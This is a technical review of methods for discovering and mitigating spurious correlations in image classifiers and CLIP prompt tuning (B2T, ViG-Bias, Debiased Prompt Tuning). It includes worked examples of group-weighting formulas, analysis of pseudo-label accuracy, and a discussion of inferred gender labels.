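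CLIP's embeddings do not separate every attribute this well. *FairerCLIP* (2024), which proposes a way to debias CLIP's zero-shot predictions, reports a case where poorly separated features made prediction difficult.

### Bias-to-Text: finding the attribute's name

Ghosal and Li's procedure works only if someone already suspects the background. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, proposed a way to get the name from a classifier's errors. Their method, Bias-to-Text or B2T, has six steps:

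1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and collect the validation images it misclassifies, separately for each class.
2. Generate a caption for each of these images with a captioning model.
3. Extract up to 20 keywords from the captions.
4. Use CLIP to score how much more closely each keyword matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones.
5. Put the high-scoring keywords into prompts and use CLIP to assign each training image to a group.
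6. Train a new classifier on these groups with Group DRO.

The score in step 4 is

score(a) = sim(a, misclassified images) − sim(a, correctly classified images)

where sim is the average cosine similarity between keyword a and a set of images from one class. It filters out words that are common in the captions but have nothing to do with the errors. For waterbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "bird" −0.09. (Differences between cosines cannot exceed 2, so the published scores must be scaled up, probably by 100.) "Beach" scored 2.45 for landbirds, and "man" scored 1.06 for blond people, just above the threshold of 1.0 that Kim and colleagues used for Waterbirds. In a separate list of keywords for CelebA, the classifier recognised blond hair in only 38.2% of the images associated with "man", compared with 86.0% of all blond people.

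Like JTT, B2T assumes that an ordinarily trained classifier makes many of its errors on minority images. B2T describes the errors with keywords that a person can read, whereas JTT's error set is only a list of images. If the errors had nothing to do with the background, the keywords would probably show it.

The keywords still need checking. "Seagull" scored 3.10 for landbirds, although gulls count as waterbirds in this dataset. Some of these images may have the wrong class label, or the captioning model may have mistaken birds in front of the sea for gulls. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning and scoring models can be biased, and leave the final judgement to the user. They also found that five captioning models produced the same main keywords, including "man", "forest" and "beach", but differed on more specific ones such as "rainforest" and "lake".

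With ResNet-50, B2T reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ordinary training, 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT, and 89.9% and 90.0% for Group DRO with human annotations. Kim and colleagues suggest that B2T may have done better than human annotations because the annotations contain errors, but the differences are too small to need an explanation. On CelebA, classifying one more blond man in the test set correctly would raise that group's accuracy by more than the 0.4-point difference. As with PG-DRO, the settings were those with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and the paper does not specify who or what labelled the validation groups.

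On a two-class version of MetaShift, B2T found "street" and "parked" for misclassified cats and "room" and "sleeping" for misclassified dogs. Kim and colleagues varied the share of minority images:

| Minority share | Ordinary training | B2T | Group DRO with human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

B2T came close to human annotation throughout, but neither did well at 1%, because accurate group labels cannot make up for having very few minority images to learn from.

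Adding an irrelevant keyword did little harm. When Kim and colleagues added "face" to "man" on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.4% to 90.0%. This does not show what happens if B2T misses the right keyword altogether and Group DRO balances groups unrelated to the problem.

B2T also found unexpected attributes that nobody had annotated. On ImageNet, it linked "flower" to ants that CLIP mistook for bees, and "baby" to stethoscopes that CLIP mistook for baby pacifiers. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, it linked "cave" to misclassified wardrobes, which Kim and colleagues trace to dark rooms in poorer homes. But the retraining experiments cover only Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, where researchers already knew the spurious attributes.

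The method also depends on captions that describe the image accurately. For chest X-rays, the captioning model produced phrases such as "broken nose". Kim and colleagues conclude that fields like medical imaging would need a specialised captioning model.

### Captioning only what the classifier used

A caption describes the whole image, including things that had no effect on the classifier. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses Grad-CAM to find the regions behind the classifier's prediction and hides the rest of the image before captioning. The captioning model then receives, for example, the bamboo that influenced the prediction without the bird in front of it.

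To check that these regions contain spurious attributes, they outlined the hair and the face in CelebA portraits and measured how much each overlapped the highlighted region. On images that break the usual pairing, a classifier trained in the ordinary way mostly used the face instead of the hair.

Masking made B2T better at finding minority images. Among the ten images it ranked highest for a group, the share that belonged to it rose from 92% to 97% on Waterbirds and from 64% to 70% on CelebA. Masking also works with other discovery methods. It improved FACTS, which clusters images after deliberately strengthening the classifier's bias, by 4 to 6 points on three versions of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different settings. On Waterbirds and CelebA, FACTS already scored 100%.

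With Group DRO on CelebA, the masked version of B2T reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0%, against 87.8% for the original. Kim and colleagues had reported 90.4% for the original, so most of this gain may come from differences between the two teams' training runs. Adding the keywords to CLIP's class prompts for Waterbirds, without any retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 51.0% with the basic prompts to 55.0% without masking and 63.1% with it.

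Masking works only for attributes that occupy part of the image. Marani and colleagues point out that it would miss a difference that affects every pixel, such as noise from a particular camera or scanner.

### What a gender label records

For CelebA, Ghosal and Li compared portraits with descriptions of "male" and "female". Kim and colleagues used "man" and "male" for one group and an empty string for the other, so their second group contains everyone whose portrait is not close enough to those words. In both procedures, the label depends on how closely a portrait resembles the images that accompanied such words in CLIP's training data, which hair length, make-up and clothing can all affect, and is not a record of the person's gender. Researchers measure its accuracy against CelebA's own labels, which also have only two values, so high accuracy does not mean that the label matches how the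 people in the portraits would describe themselves.

Such labels have only two categories, so they misdescribe anyone who belongs to neither, and errors are likely to fall on people whose appearance is unconventional for their gender. These errors can also undermine the method. If CLIP labels a man with long blond hair "female", he moves from the small group of blond men to the much larger group of blond women, where his portrait has less weight. The labels also create a new sensitive record about people who did not provide the information, and whoever holds that record could use it for other purposes.

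The main reply is that measuring a disparity between groups requires some record of who is in them. Marani and colleagues describe comparing performance across attributes such as gender, age or ethnicity as the typical way to detect bias. Without CelebA's gender labels, for example, CoOp's high average accuracy would have hidden its failure on blond men.

This reply is more convincing for reweighting than for auditing. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut can use only what is visible in the portrait, so a label based on appearance describes roughly the right thing. Developers can also delete the labels after training. But testing a claim that a system works equally well for men and women requires information from the people themselves, because those CLIP labels "male" are not necessarily those who call themselves men.

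An audit by gender can also miss the cause of a failure. Marani and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that fails on people with glasses because its training set contained too few of them. Comparing its accuracy for men and women might not reveal the problem, even with perfectly accurate gender labels.

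## 2025: Debiased Prompt Tuning and how it weights the groups

Debiased Prompt Tuning (DPT) first uses CLIP to label the spurious attribute in each training image, with the zero-shot procedure that Ghosal and Li had used for ordinary classifiers. It then uses CoOp to train a prompt for the frozen CLIP model, with a loss that weights the groups differently. Jiang and colleagues released DPT as a preprint in March 2025 and published it that summer at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in Rome, under the slightly different title *Debiased Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models without Annotations*.

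On Waterbirds, the method works like this:

1. Crop and resize every training image, run it through the image encoder once, and store the embedding.
2. Give each image a background pseudo-label by comparing its embedding with one description per background.
3. Combine the pseudo-labels with the class labels to form four groups, and count the images in each.
4. Put a few random vectors in front of the class names. For each batch of images, run the two prompts through the text encoder and compute the probability of the correct class for every image.
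5. Use these probabilities to update the weight of each group.
6. Multiply each image's loss by the weight of its group, and backpropagate through the text encoder to the prompt vectors. Repeat from step 4.

Training from stored embeddings rules out random crops and other altered copies of the images, because each copy would need a new embedding. Training produces an ordinary tuned prompt, which classifies new images without pseudo-labels or weights.

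### Group size and difficulty

The weight of an image in group g starts from

ŵ_g ∝ (1/N_g) · exp[η (1 − p̄_g)]

where N_g is the number of training images in the group and p̄_g is the average probability that the current prompt gives to their correct class. The number η sets how much that average matters.

On its own, the factor 1/N_g gives every group a total weight of 1, whatever its size, so large groups don't dominate the loss. The exponential factor then gives more weight to groups that the prompt currently classifies badly.

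Suppose that early in training, the average probability of the correct class is 0.95 for the 1,057 waterbirds on water and 0.40 for the 56 waterbirds on land. With η = 5, the weights are:

- Waterbirds on land: exp(5 × 0.60) / 56 = 20.09 / 56 = 0.359
- Waterbirds on water: exp(5 × 0.05) / 1,057 = 1.284 / 1,057 = 0.00121

An image of a waterbird on land therefore gets about 295 times the weight of an image of a waterbird on water. Group size contributes a factor of 19 and difficulty a factor of nearly 16.

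At η = 0, the exponential factor is always 1, so only the factor of 19 remains. DPT then balances the groups, much like the inverse-frequency weighting that Sagawa and colleagues compared with Group DRO, except that the groups come from CLIP.

### Normalising within each class

The next step divides each weight by the total weight of its class:

ŵ_g ← ŵ_g / Σₖ ŵₖ Nₖ

The sum runs over all groups k with the same class label as g. Multiplying both sides by N_g gives the group's share of its class's total weight:

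N_g ŵ_g = exp[η (1 − p̄_g)] / Σₖ exp[η (1 − p̄ₖ)]

The group sizes cancel out, so the share depends only on how well the prompt classifies each group. In the example, waterbirds on land have a share of 20.09 / (20.09 + 1.28), or 94%, compared with 5% under ordinary training.

Jiang and colleagues include this step to prevent class imbalance. The table shows its effect on all four groups. The average probabilities for the landbirds are also invented. The last three columns give each group's share of the total weight.

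| Group | Average probability (invented) | η = 0 | η = 5, before normalising | η = 5, after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.97 | 25% | 4% | 12% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.75 | 25% | 13% | 38% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.40 | 25% | 77% | 47% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.95 | 25% | 5% | 3% |

Without normalisation, the two groups of waterbirds would together have 82% of the weight, although waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. The prompt would then favour "waterbird" whatever the picture showed. Normalisation gives each class half the weight. At η = 0 normalisation changes nothing here, because each class has two groups, so the classes are already balanced.

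Even after normalisation, the weights at η = 5 overcorrect by far. Among images with land backgrounds, waterbirds now have 79% of the weight, so a land background has become evidence for "waterbird". If these weights stayed fixed, the prompt could learn the reverse of the original shortcut.

DPT therefore recalculates the weights throughout training. As the prompt gets better at classifying waterbirds on land, their share shrinks back towards one half. The next table compares the early stage of the example with a later one, when the average probability has risen to 0.80 for waterbirds on land and fallen to 0.90 for waterbirds on water.

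| η | Early: land group's share of the class | Early: weight of a land image relative to a water image | Later: share | Later: relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19 | 50% | 19 |
| 5 | 94% | 295 | 62% | 31 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 4,619 | 73% | 51 |

If the prompt ever did worse on waterbirds on water, that group would get the larger share instead.

In experiments with CLIP's ViT-L/14, Jiang and colleagues found that values of η from 5 to 10 worked well and that an extremely large η could do harm. This may be because a large η makes the formula very sensitive to small differences. At η = 50, a difference of only 0.1 between the two average probabilities would give one group 99% of the class's weight, and almost all of that weight would move to the other group if the order of the averages reversed.

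### Smoothing the weights

DPT re-estimates the weights in every batch. To keep them stable, it moves them only part of the way towards each new estimate:

w_g ← (1 − m) w_g + m ŵ_g, with m = 0.3

Smoothing matters because a batch contains few images from the smallest group. A random batch of 64 Waterbirds images has on average 0.75 waterbirds on land, and nearly half of all batches have none. An estimate based on one batch can therefore depend on a single image. With η = 5, if a batch has only one waterbird on land, the formula gives its group 56% of the class's weight when that image has a probability of 0.90, and 99% when the probability is 0.05. With smoothing, a group that had 94% before the batch with the 0.90 image drops to 83% instead of 56%.

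Jiang and colleagues do not specify what happens when a group is missing from a batch. The obvious choice would be to keep the group's previous weight. Missing groups are less of a problem in CelebA, because a batch of 1,024 portraits contains about nine blond men.

### How the rule differs from Group DRO

Group DRO multiplies a group's current weight by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss and η is a step size (unrelated to the η in DPT), so differences between groups accumulate. Suppose waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.92 and 0.05 (about what probabilities of 0.40 and 0.95 would give), and the step size is 0.1. The land group has 70% of their combined weight after ten updates of each group and 99% after fifty, and its share keeps approaching 100%. In DPT, the share would settle at 94% with η = 5, because the weights depend on current probabilities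 and old estimates fade. After ten updates, the original weight contributes only 3%.

Group DRO also normalises the weights over all groups together, so one class can lose nearly all its weight, whereas in DPT each class always keeps the same total.

Group DRO has a clearer goal than DPT. It minimises the highest group loss, and Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, the expected error of their algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof would not cover prompt tuning, where the loss passes through a deep text encoder. Jiang and colleagues offer no comparable proof for DPT and do not derive its weights from an objective, so the weighting rule is a heuristic and should be judged by its results.

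### Where the rule comes from

Most of DPT's formula resembles two earlier methods that Jiang and colleagues also use as baselines. One of them is BPA, the clustering method from *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*. BPA weights each cluster by its average loss divided by its size, and it smooths the weights with the same constant as DPT, 0.3. DPT uses CLIP's groups instead of clusters, and an exponential of the average error probability instead of the average loss.

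This substitution makes little difference early in training. In the waterbird example, BPA's rule would give a land image about 340 times the weight of a water image, close to DPT's 295. The rules diverge later in training. When the groups' average probabilities reach 0.97 and 0.99, the harder group's loss is still three times the easier group's, so BPA would give it three times the total weight. DPT with η = 5 would give it only 11% more total weight than the easier group.

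Using probabilities also limits the influence of mislabelled images. A mislabelled image can have a very high loss, but it can lower the average probability of a group of 56 by at most 0.018, which raises the group's factor by about 9% at η = 5. By contrast, one image with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.12 to the group's average loss, which can more than double the group's weight in BPA once its other losses are small.

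The BPA paper also tested the two parts of its weight separately. With a ResNet-18 on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.0% without weights, 57.4% with the loss factor alone, 76.6% with the size factor alone and 82.5% with both. If DPT behaves similarly, most of its benefit comes from 1/N_g and less from the exponential factor. The groups themselves would then matter more than the exact value of η.

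AFR, the method from *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, used a similar exponential factor before DPT. AFR computes its weights only once, and because it doesn't divide images into groups, its exponential factor has to compensate for group size as well as difficulty. With AFR's setting of γ = 4.4, waterbirds on land would have 37% of their class's weight if every image had its group's average probability. DPT already balances the groups through 1/N_g, so its exponential factor gives harder groups more than an equal share of the weight.

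### The temperature of 30

The weights depend on the predicted probabilities, and so on the temperature. If DPT divided the cosine similarities by 30, as the printed formula does, every two-class probability would fall between 48.3% and 51.7%. The average probabilities of two groups could then differ by at most 0.033, and at η = 5 the harder group's total weight could be at most 18% higher than the easier group's. The weights would hardly depend on difficulty, and the probabilities of 0.40 and 0.95 in the example would be impossible.

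Presumably the code multiplies by 30, equivalent to dividing by about 0.033. This is still a softer setting than usual. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024), all the CLIP models in the study had learned a temperature of exactly 0.01, a multiplier of 100, and most work that tunes CLIP keeps this value. To reach a probability of 95%, the correct class needs a lead of 0.10 in cosine similarity with a multiplier of 30, but only 0.03 with a multiplier of 100.

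According to the same guide, higher temperatures degraded CLIP when its training continued on new data. DPT avoids this problem because it leaves the encoders frozen, but the multiplier still affects the choice of η. Values from 5 to 10 worked with the probabilities that Jiang and colleagues used, and DPT might need a different value with CLIP's usual temperature.

### Training settings and cost

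Jiang and colleagues trained DPT for 50 epochs by stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell to 0.0001. They used a batch size of 64 and 6 prompt vectors on Waterbirds and MetaShift, and a batch size of 1,024 and 12 prompt vectors on CelebA. CoOp uses 16 prompt vectors by default. DPT uses the full training sets, whereas Zhou and colleagues designed CoOp for small samples of at most 16 images per class and trained it for up to 200 epochs.

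The DPT paper states that the method trains fewer than 4,096 parameters. This fits 6 vectors of 512 parameters each (3,072 in total), but not the 12 vectors used for CelebA (6,144). Both prompts are tiny compared with the model.

Whether DPT needs group annotations also depends on how its settings were chosen. When Jiang and colleagues compared sources of pseudo-labels, they changed the groups in both the training and validation sets. This suggests that CLIP labelled the validation images too, so nobody had to annotate them.

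DPT's published formulas do not rescale the weights within each batch, leaving open whether a reimplementation should. After normalisation, the weights of all images in a class sum to 1, so the weights of the whole Waterbirds training set sum to 2. A batch of 64 images then has a total weight of about 0.03, compared with 1 when the loss is an ordinary average. Without rescaling, the learning rate would have a much weaker effect. BPA solves this by rescaling the weights within each batch.

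The table gives training times in minutes with ViT-L/14. The times for Group DRO and BPA are for versions that Jiang and colleagues adapted to prompt tuning, and AFR trains a linear probe.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | 3.3 | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| DPT | 4.7 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Group DRO | 5.2 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| BPA | 7.0 | 15.8 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive adapters | 30.0 | 270.0 | 20.0 |

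DPT and Group DRO take about the same time because they tune the same kind of prompt and differ only in how they set the weights. The table's time for Group DRO doesn't include annotating the training images by hand. None of the times include encoding the images, since every method started from stored embeddings.

The contrastive adapters of Zhang and Ré took more than six times as long as DPT on Waterbirds and 29 times as long on CelebA. Part of this difference may come from the training schedule, because Jiang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every baseline except this one. The AFR paper reports that retraining the last layer on stored embeddings often takes less than a minute, compared with the 11.7 minutes listed here for CelebA. The times therefore apply to these particular runs, and other implementations could be faster.

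Fifty epochs of DPT take about 3,750 steps on Waterbirds and 7,950 on CelebA, which works out to 0.075 and 0.070 seconds per step. A step takes no longer on CelebA even though its batches are 16 times larger. Most of each step is probably spent running the two prompts through the text encoder and backpropagating through it, which takes equally long for any number of images.

### What DPT requires

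Jiang and colleagues name two main limits of DPT. First, someone has to name the spurious attribute, so they see DPT as most suitable for fairness problems and for tasks where experts know what might mislead a model. Second, CLIP must be able to recognise the attribute from a text description, which excludes, for example, adversarial perturbations (small changes to an image designed to cause errors).

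The weighting makes recognition errors harmful. If CLIP mistakes a water background for land, an image of a waterbird on water is grouped with the waterbirds on land and gets that group's weight, which in the early stage of the example is hundreds of times the correct weight. Training on that image then strengthens the shortcut that the weights are meant to remove.

The name of the spurious attribute may not have to be exactly right. Sagawa and colleagues ran Group DRO on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender, and added four attributes largely unrelated to the problem, such as smiling and eyeglasses. Together with hair colour, these made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% with ordinary training. However, people supplied these labels, and nobody has published the same test for DPT.

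Jiang and colleagues also write that DPT extends easily from one spurious attribute to several, but all their experiments use one. Each additional attribute with two values doubles the number of groups, and some of them may be very small. If a second attribute split the 56 waterbirds on land into groups of 54 and 2, waterbirds would have four groups, and at η = 0 each would get a quarter of the class's weight. The group of two pictures would count as much as each of the larger groups, so a wrong pseudo-label on either picture would have a large effect.

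Results for Group DRO in the BPA paper suggest that this can be a problem. For blond hair on CelebA, its average accuracy over the groups was 91.4% with gender as the only spurious attribute. Adding heavy make-up as a second spurious attribute lowered this to 81.1%, below the 83.6% that ordinary training reached on the same groups. Adding smiling instead of make-up left accuracy at 91.7%.

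## 2025: how accurate the pseudo-labels are, and what they do for worst-group accuracy

DPT can give a mislabelled image hundreds of times its proper weight, so its results depend heavily on how often CLIP gets the spurious attribute wrong. Jiang and colleagues checked CLIP's pseudo-labels against the true attributes in all three datasets. They measured the labels' worst-group accuracy, which is the share of correct labels in the group where that share is lowest.

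They compared zero-shot labelling with two older ways of guessing the groups. Clustering compresses the image embeddings with UMAP and divides them into as many clusters as the attribute has values. The confidence method, like JTT, treats the examples that an ordinarily trained model misclassifies as the minority of each class.

| Source of the labels | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 |
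|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 72.0% | 97.1% | 85.3% | 68.1% | 95.8% | 84.9% |
| Clustering | 17.9% | 62.4% | 13.3% | 57.1% | 95.5% | 16.8% |
| Confidence | 16.1% | 16.5% | 40.3% | 5.4% | 12.9% | 37.2% |

Random guessing between two values would score about 50% in every group, so a figure far below that means the labels are systematically wrong for at least one group. In those cases, the clusters probably follow some other property of the images. On CelebA with ResNet-50, however, the clusters match gender almost as well as the zero-shot labels do.

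The confidence method can hardly work on CelebA, because an ordinarily trained model correctly classifies nearly everyone without blond hair, both men and women. The method therefore puts nearly all of them in the same group, which mislabels one of the two largest groups in the dataset.

### Training with different labels

Jiang and colleagues then trained ViT-L/14 prompts with each kind of label, keeping DPT's weighting rule and settings the same. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the labels and of the resulting classifier, with plain CoOp for comparison.

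| Source of the labels | Waterbirds, labels | Waterbirds, classifier | CelebA, labels | CelebA, classifier | MetaShift, labels | MetaShift, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True attributes | 100% | 87.1% | 100% | 88.3% | 100% | 92.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 72.0% | 86.5% | 97.1% | 88.4% | 85.3% | 93.8% |
| Clustering | 17.9% | 47.8% | 62.4% | 83.9% | 13.3% | 92.3% |
| Confidence | 16.1% | 63.2% | 16.5% | 55.6% | 40.3% | 91.6% |
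| None (CoOp) | – | 58.4% | – | 23.9% | – | 90.8% |

CLIP's labels worked about as well as the true ones. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, the 0.6-point difference on Waterbirds is about four of that group's 642 test images. Clustering left the Waterbirds classifier 10.6 points below CoOp, so balancing the wrong groups can be worse than not balancing.

The confidence labels for CelebA are very poor, yet worst-group accuracy with them was almost 32 points higher than CoOp's. Class balance may explain much of this gain, because DPT gives each class half the total weight whatever the groups are. A run with random group labels would show how much, but Jiang and colleagues do not report one.

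On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy hardly depends on label quality. Clustering mislabelled most of at least one group and still produced the same worst-group accuracy as the true attributes. The four label sources give results within 2.2 points of each other, a difference of one or two images if the worst group has 65. The evidence that accurate labels matter therefore comes from Waterbirds and CelebA.

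The experiment changed the labels in both the training and validation sets, so a low score could mean that the labels produced bad weights or that they led to a bad choice of when to stop training. The second effect could be large, since JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds when its developers tuned it without group annotations. Training with cluster labels and validating with true ones would separate the two effects.

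If the validation labels matter this much, a small annotation budget may be best spent on them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) makes a similar recommendation for a method that learns image weights from a small set with group labels. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the class labels outside that set were wrong.

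### How wrong labels fill a small group

A labeller that is 90% accurate can still produce a group of mostly mislabelled images. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 images of waterbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. If the labeller marks 10% of the waterbirds on water as "land", it wrongly adds about 106 images to the land group. Even if it labels all 56 land images correctly, they make up only 35% of the resulting 162.

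For the same reason, the implications of the 72.0% for CLIP's Waterbirds labels could differ greatly depending on which group has the 28% error rate, which Jiang and colleagues do not specify. The table shows the effect of that error rate in each group if the labels for the rest of the class were perfect.

| Group with 28% wrong labels | Images in the wrong group | Effect on the minority pseudo-group of that class |
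|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 16 | Loses 16 of 56 images, all the rest genuine |
| Landbirds on water | 52 | Loses 52 of 184 images, all the rest genuine |
| Waterbirds on water | 296 | 16% genuine |
| Landbirds on land | 979 | 16% genuine |

CLIP mislabels the background more often for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water, which is probably less harmful than the reverse. In Ghosal and Li's labels, the error rates were 16.1% and 1.7% respectively, probably because the bird itself makes CLIP more likely to choose "water". At those rates, giving both pseudo-groups equal weight would give waterbirds that are actually on land 37% of the waterbird class's total weight. If the two error rates were swapped, their share would be only 12%.

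The same may be true of CelebA if blond hair makes CLIP more likely to choose "female", but no published figures show this. Even a small error rate matters there. If CLIP mislabelled 2.9% of the blond women, the most its score of 97.1% allows, 664 of them would be grouped with the 1,387 blond men and make up about a third of that group.

### Why reweighting can survive some errors

Reweighting can weaken the correlation even when a pseudo-group is impure. In the example with 35% genuine images, equal weights for the two pseudo-groups would give waterbirds on land 17% of their class's weight. This is well below the ideal 50% but more than three times the 5% they have in ordinary training.

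DPT's adjustment for difficulty may help further, although nobody has tested this separately. Suppose the prompt gives the correct class an average probability of 0.40 for waterbirds on land and 0.95 for those on water. The mixed group then averages 0.76, which is still low enough for DPT to give it extra weight. With η = 5, the share of the genuine land images rises from 17% to 25%.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise via Regularized Annotation*, worked out how quickly the benefit of balancing fades. They assume that each attribute label is wrong with probability p, whatever the image shows. If minority images make up a share m of their class, the share that carries the minority label is

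m_p = (1 − p) m + p (1 − m)

After balancing by these labels, the true minority share is

½ · [(1 − p) m / m_p + p m / (1 − m_p)]

The first fraction is the share of the pseudo-minority group that is truly minority images, and the second is the share of the other group that is missed minority images. The table uses m = 5%. Its last column uses the earlier worked example, in which the core feature alone classifies 90% of birds correctly.

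| Wrong attribute labels | True minority share after balancing | Accuracy on minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 36% | 85% |
| 5% | 25% | 80% |
| 10% | 16% | 74% |
| 20% | 9% | 65% |
| 50% | 5% | 55% |

The first few percent of errors in the pseudo-labels lower worst-group accuracy the most. At a 50% error rate, the labels contain no information, and balancing with them gives the same result as ordinary training. Stromberg and colleagues prove that balancing never does worse than ordinary training in a simplified model with random errors. Systematic errors can make it do worse, as those in the Waterbirds clusters probably did.

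They also tested random label errors on CelebA by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy was 87.3% with correct labels, 83.8% with 5% of them wrong, 79.2% with 10% and 77.3% with 20%. Errors hardly mattered on Waterbirds, but only because the retraining images came from the evenly split validation set. DPT trains on the skewed training set, so the Waterbirds result is weak evidence of how label errors would affect it.

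Their own method, RAD-UW, ignores attribute labels and gives more weight to the examples that a heavily regularised linear model misclassifies. It reached 83.5% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, about the same as balancing the groups with 5% of the labels wrong. In this experiment, balancing with attribute labels therefore beat RAD-UW only when fewer than about 5% of them were wrong. CLIP's gender labels are that accurate, but its background labels for the worst Waterbirds group are not.

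### Systematic errors and Group DRO

Group DRO also loses worst-group accuracy when its group labels are wrong. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, ran it on ResNet-50 networks with three kinds of inferred labels. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with labels from an ordinary model's predictions, 77.2% with labels from EIIL, 80.2% with labels from their own method, GIC, and 89.9% with true labels. On CelebA, the figures in the same order were 77.2%, 81.7%, 82.1% and 87.2%.

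GIC trains a classifier whose output correlates with the class in the training data but does so differently in a second dataset. This makes the classifier favour spurious attributes, because a core feature should have the same relation to the class in both datasets. Han and Zou found that GIC's mistakes on CelebA were mostly women with short hair it labelled as men. Such mistakes put blond women into the small group of blond men, which weakens methods that resample or reweight the groups.

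These mistakes could also help. A blond woman with short hair breaks the usual pairing of blond hair with long hair, even though her gender label is wrong. Han and Zou use this to explain GIC's results with Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. With GIC's imperfect groups, Mixup reached 89.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.3% for a similar method with true labels. CLIP's gender labels may help select useful images in the same way, but this is a conjecture.

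A classifier can look robust on pseudo-groups and still fail on the real ones. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a general bound, which implies that a group's true accuracy can be lower than its pseudo-group's accuracy by at most the total variation distance between the two groups. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two groups' distributions assign to the same set of images.

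In the Waterbirds example, 65% of the images in the pseudo-group don't belong there, so the distance can be as large as 0.65. An accuracy of 90% on the pseudo-group then guarantees only 25% on real waterbirds on land. Counting images gives a better bound. To reach 90%, the classifier must get about 40 of the 56 genuine images (71%) right, even if it gets all 106 misassigned images right.

The same paper shows that the rate of wrong labels among a group's true members can replace the distance, but only if the errors leave the group's size unchanged. The Waterbirds example violates this condition because the group almost tripled in size, even though all 56 genuine images are labelled correctly. A check of pseudo-labels should therefore include a sample of images from each small pseudo-group, as well as a count of how many true members CLIP found.

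DPT gives every image a pseudo-label, however close the two similarities are. It could instead leave uncertain images unlabelled. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) studies training sets with group labels for about 10% of the images and finds that minority accuracy rises as this share grows.

Wrong *class* labels are a separate problem. In a small experiment in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), 20% of one group's class labels were wrong, which kept its loss above the other groups' loss. Group DRO ended up training only on that group, even though it was one of the two large ones. DPT would also favour such a group, but less strongly. If the group's average probability levelled off at 0.8, its difficulty factor at η = 5 would be about 2.7 times that of a perfectly classified group.

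### DPT and its rivals

Jiang and colleagues compared DPT with five methods that use group annotations. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Annotated sets | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFR | Validation | 76.0 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 62.1 | 83.2 | 81.7 |
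| BPA | Validation | 67.7 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 85.0 |
| Contrastive adapter | Validation | 86.9 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 74.3 |
| DPS+RNS | Validation | 88.2 | 84.8 | 93.7 | 75.4 | 81.5 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 87.4 | 88.9 | 92.8 | 83.7 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| DPT | None | 86.5 | 88.4 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 90.0 | 87.7 |

All figures are averages of three runs, published without their spread. Ghosal and Li reported standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5 points for their three-run results. If DPT's runs vary by about 1 point, two three-run averages can easily differ by 1 point by chance. The runs also share one set of pseudo-labels and one test set, so their spread would not show how much the result depends on either.

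Three runs are enough to show that DPT beats CoOp on CelebA, by more than 64 points, and that CLIP's labels beat clustering on Waterbirds. They are too few to rank DPT and Group DRO on ViT-L/14, where the two are within a point of each other on every dataset, or to show that CLIP's labels are better than true labels on MetaShift, where the difference is about one image.

Jiang and colleagues' claim that DPT significantly outperforms DPS+RNS is true for CelebA and for most of the ResNet-50 results. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, however, DPS+RNS scores 1.7 points higher, with the help of an annotated validation set. The contrastive adapter scores higher than DPT on Waterbirds with both encoders, though only by 0.4 points with ViT-L/14.

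DPT's weighting rule seems to matter less than its pseudo-labels. With true attributes, the rule reached 87.1%, 88.3% and 92.3% on the three datasets, while Group DRO with the same information reached 87.4%, 88.9% and 92.8%. DPT's advantage is that it comes close to these results without the annotations.

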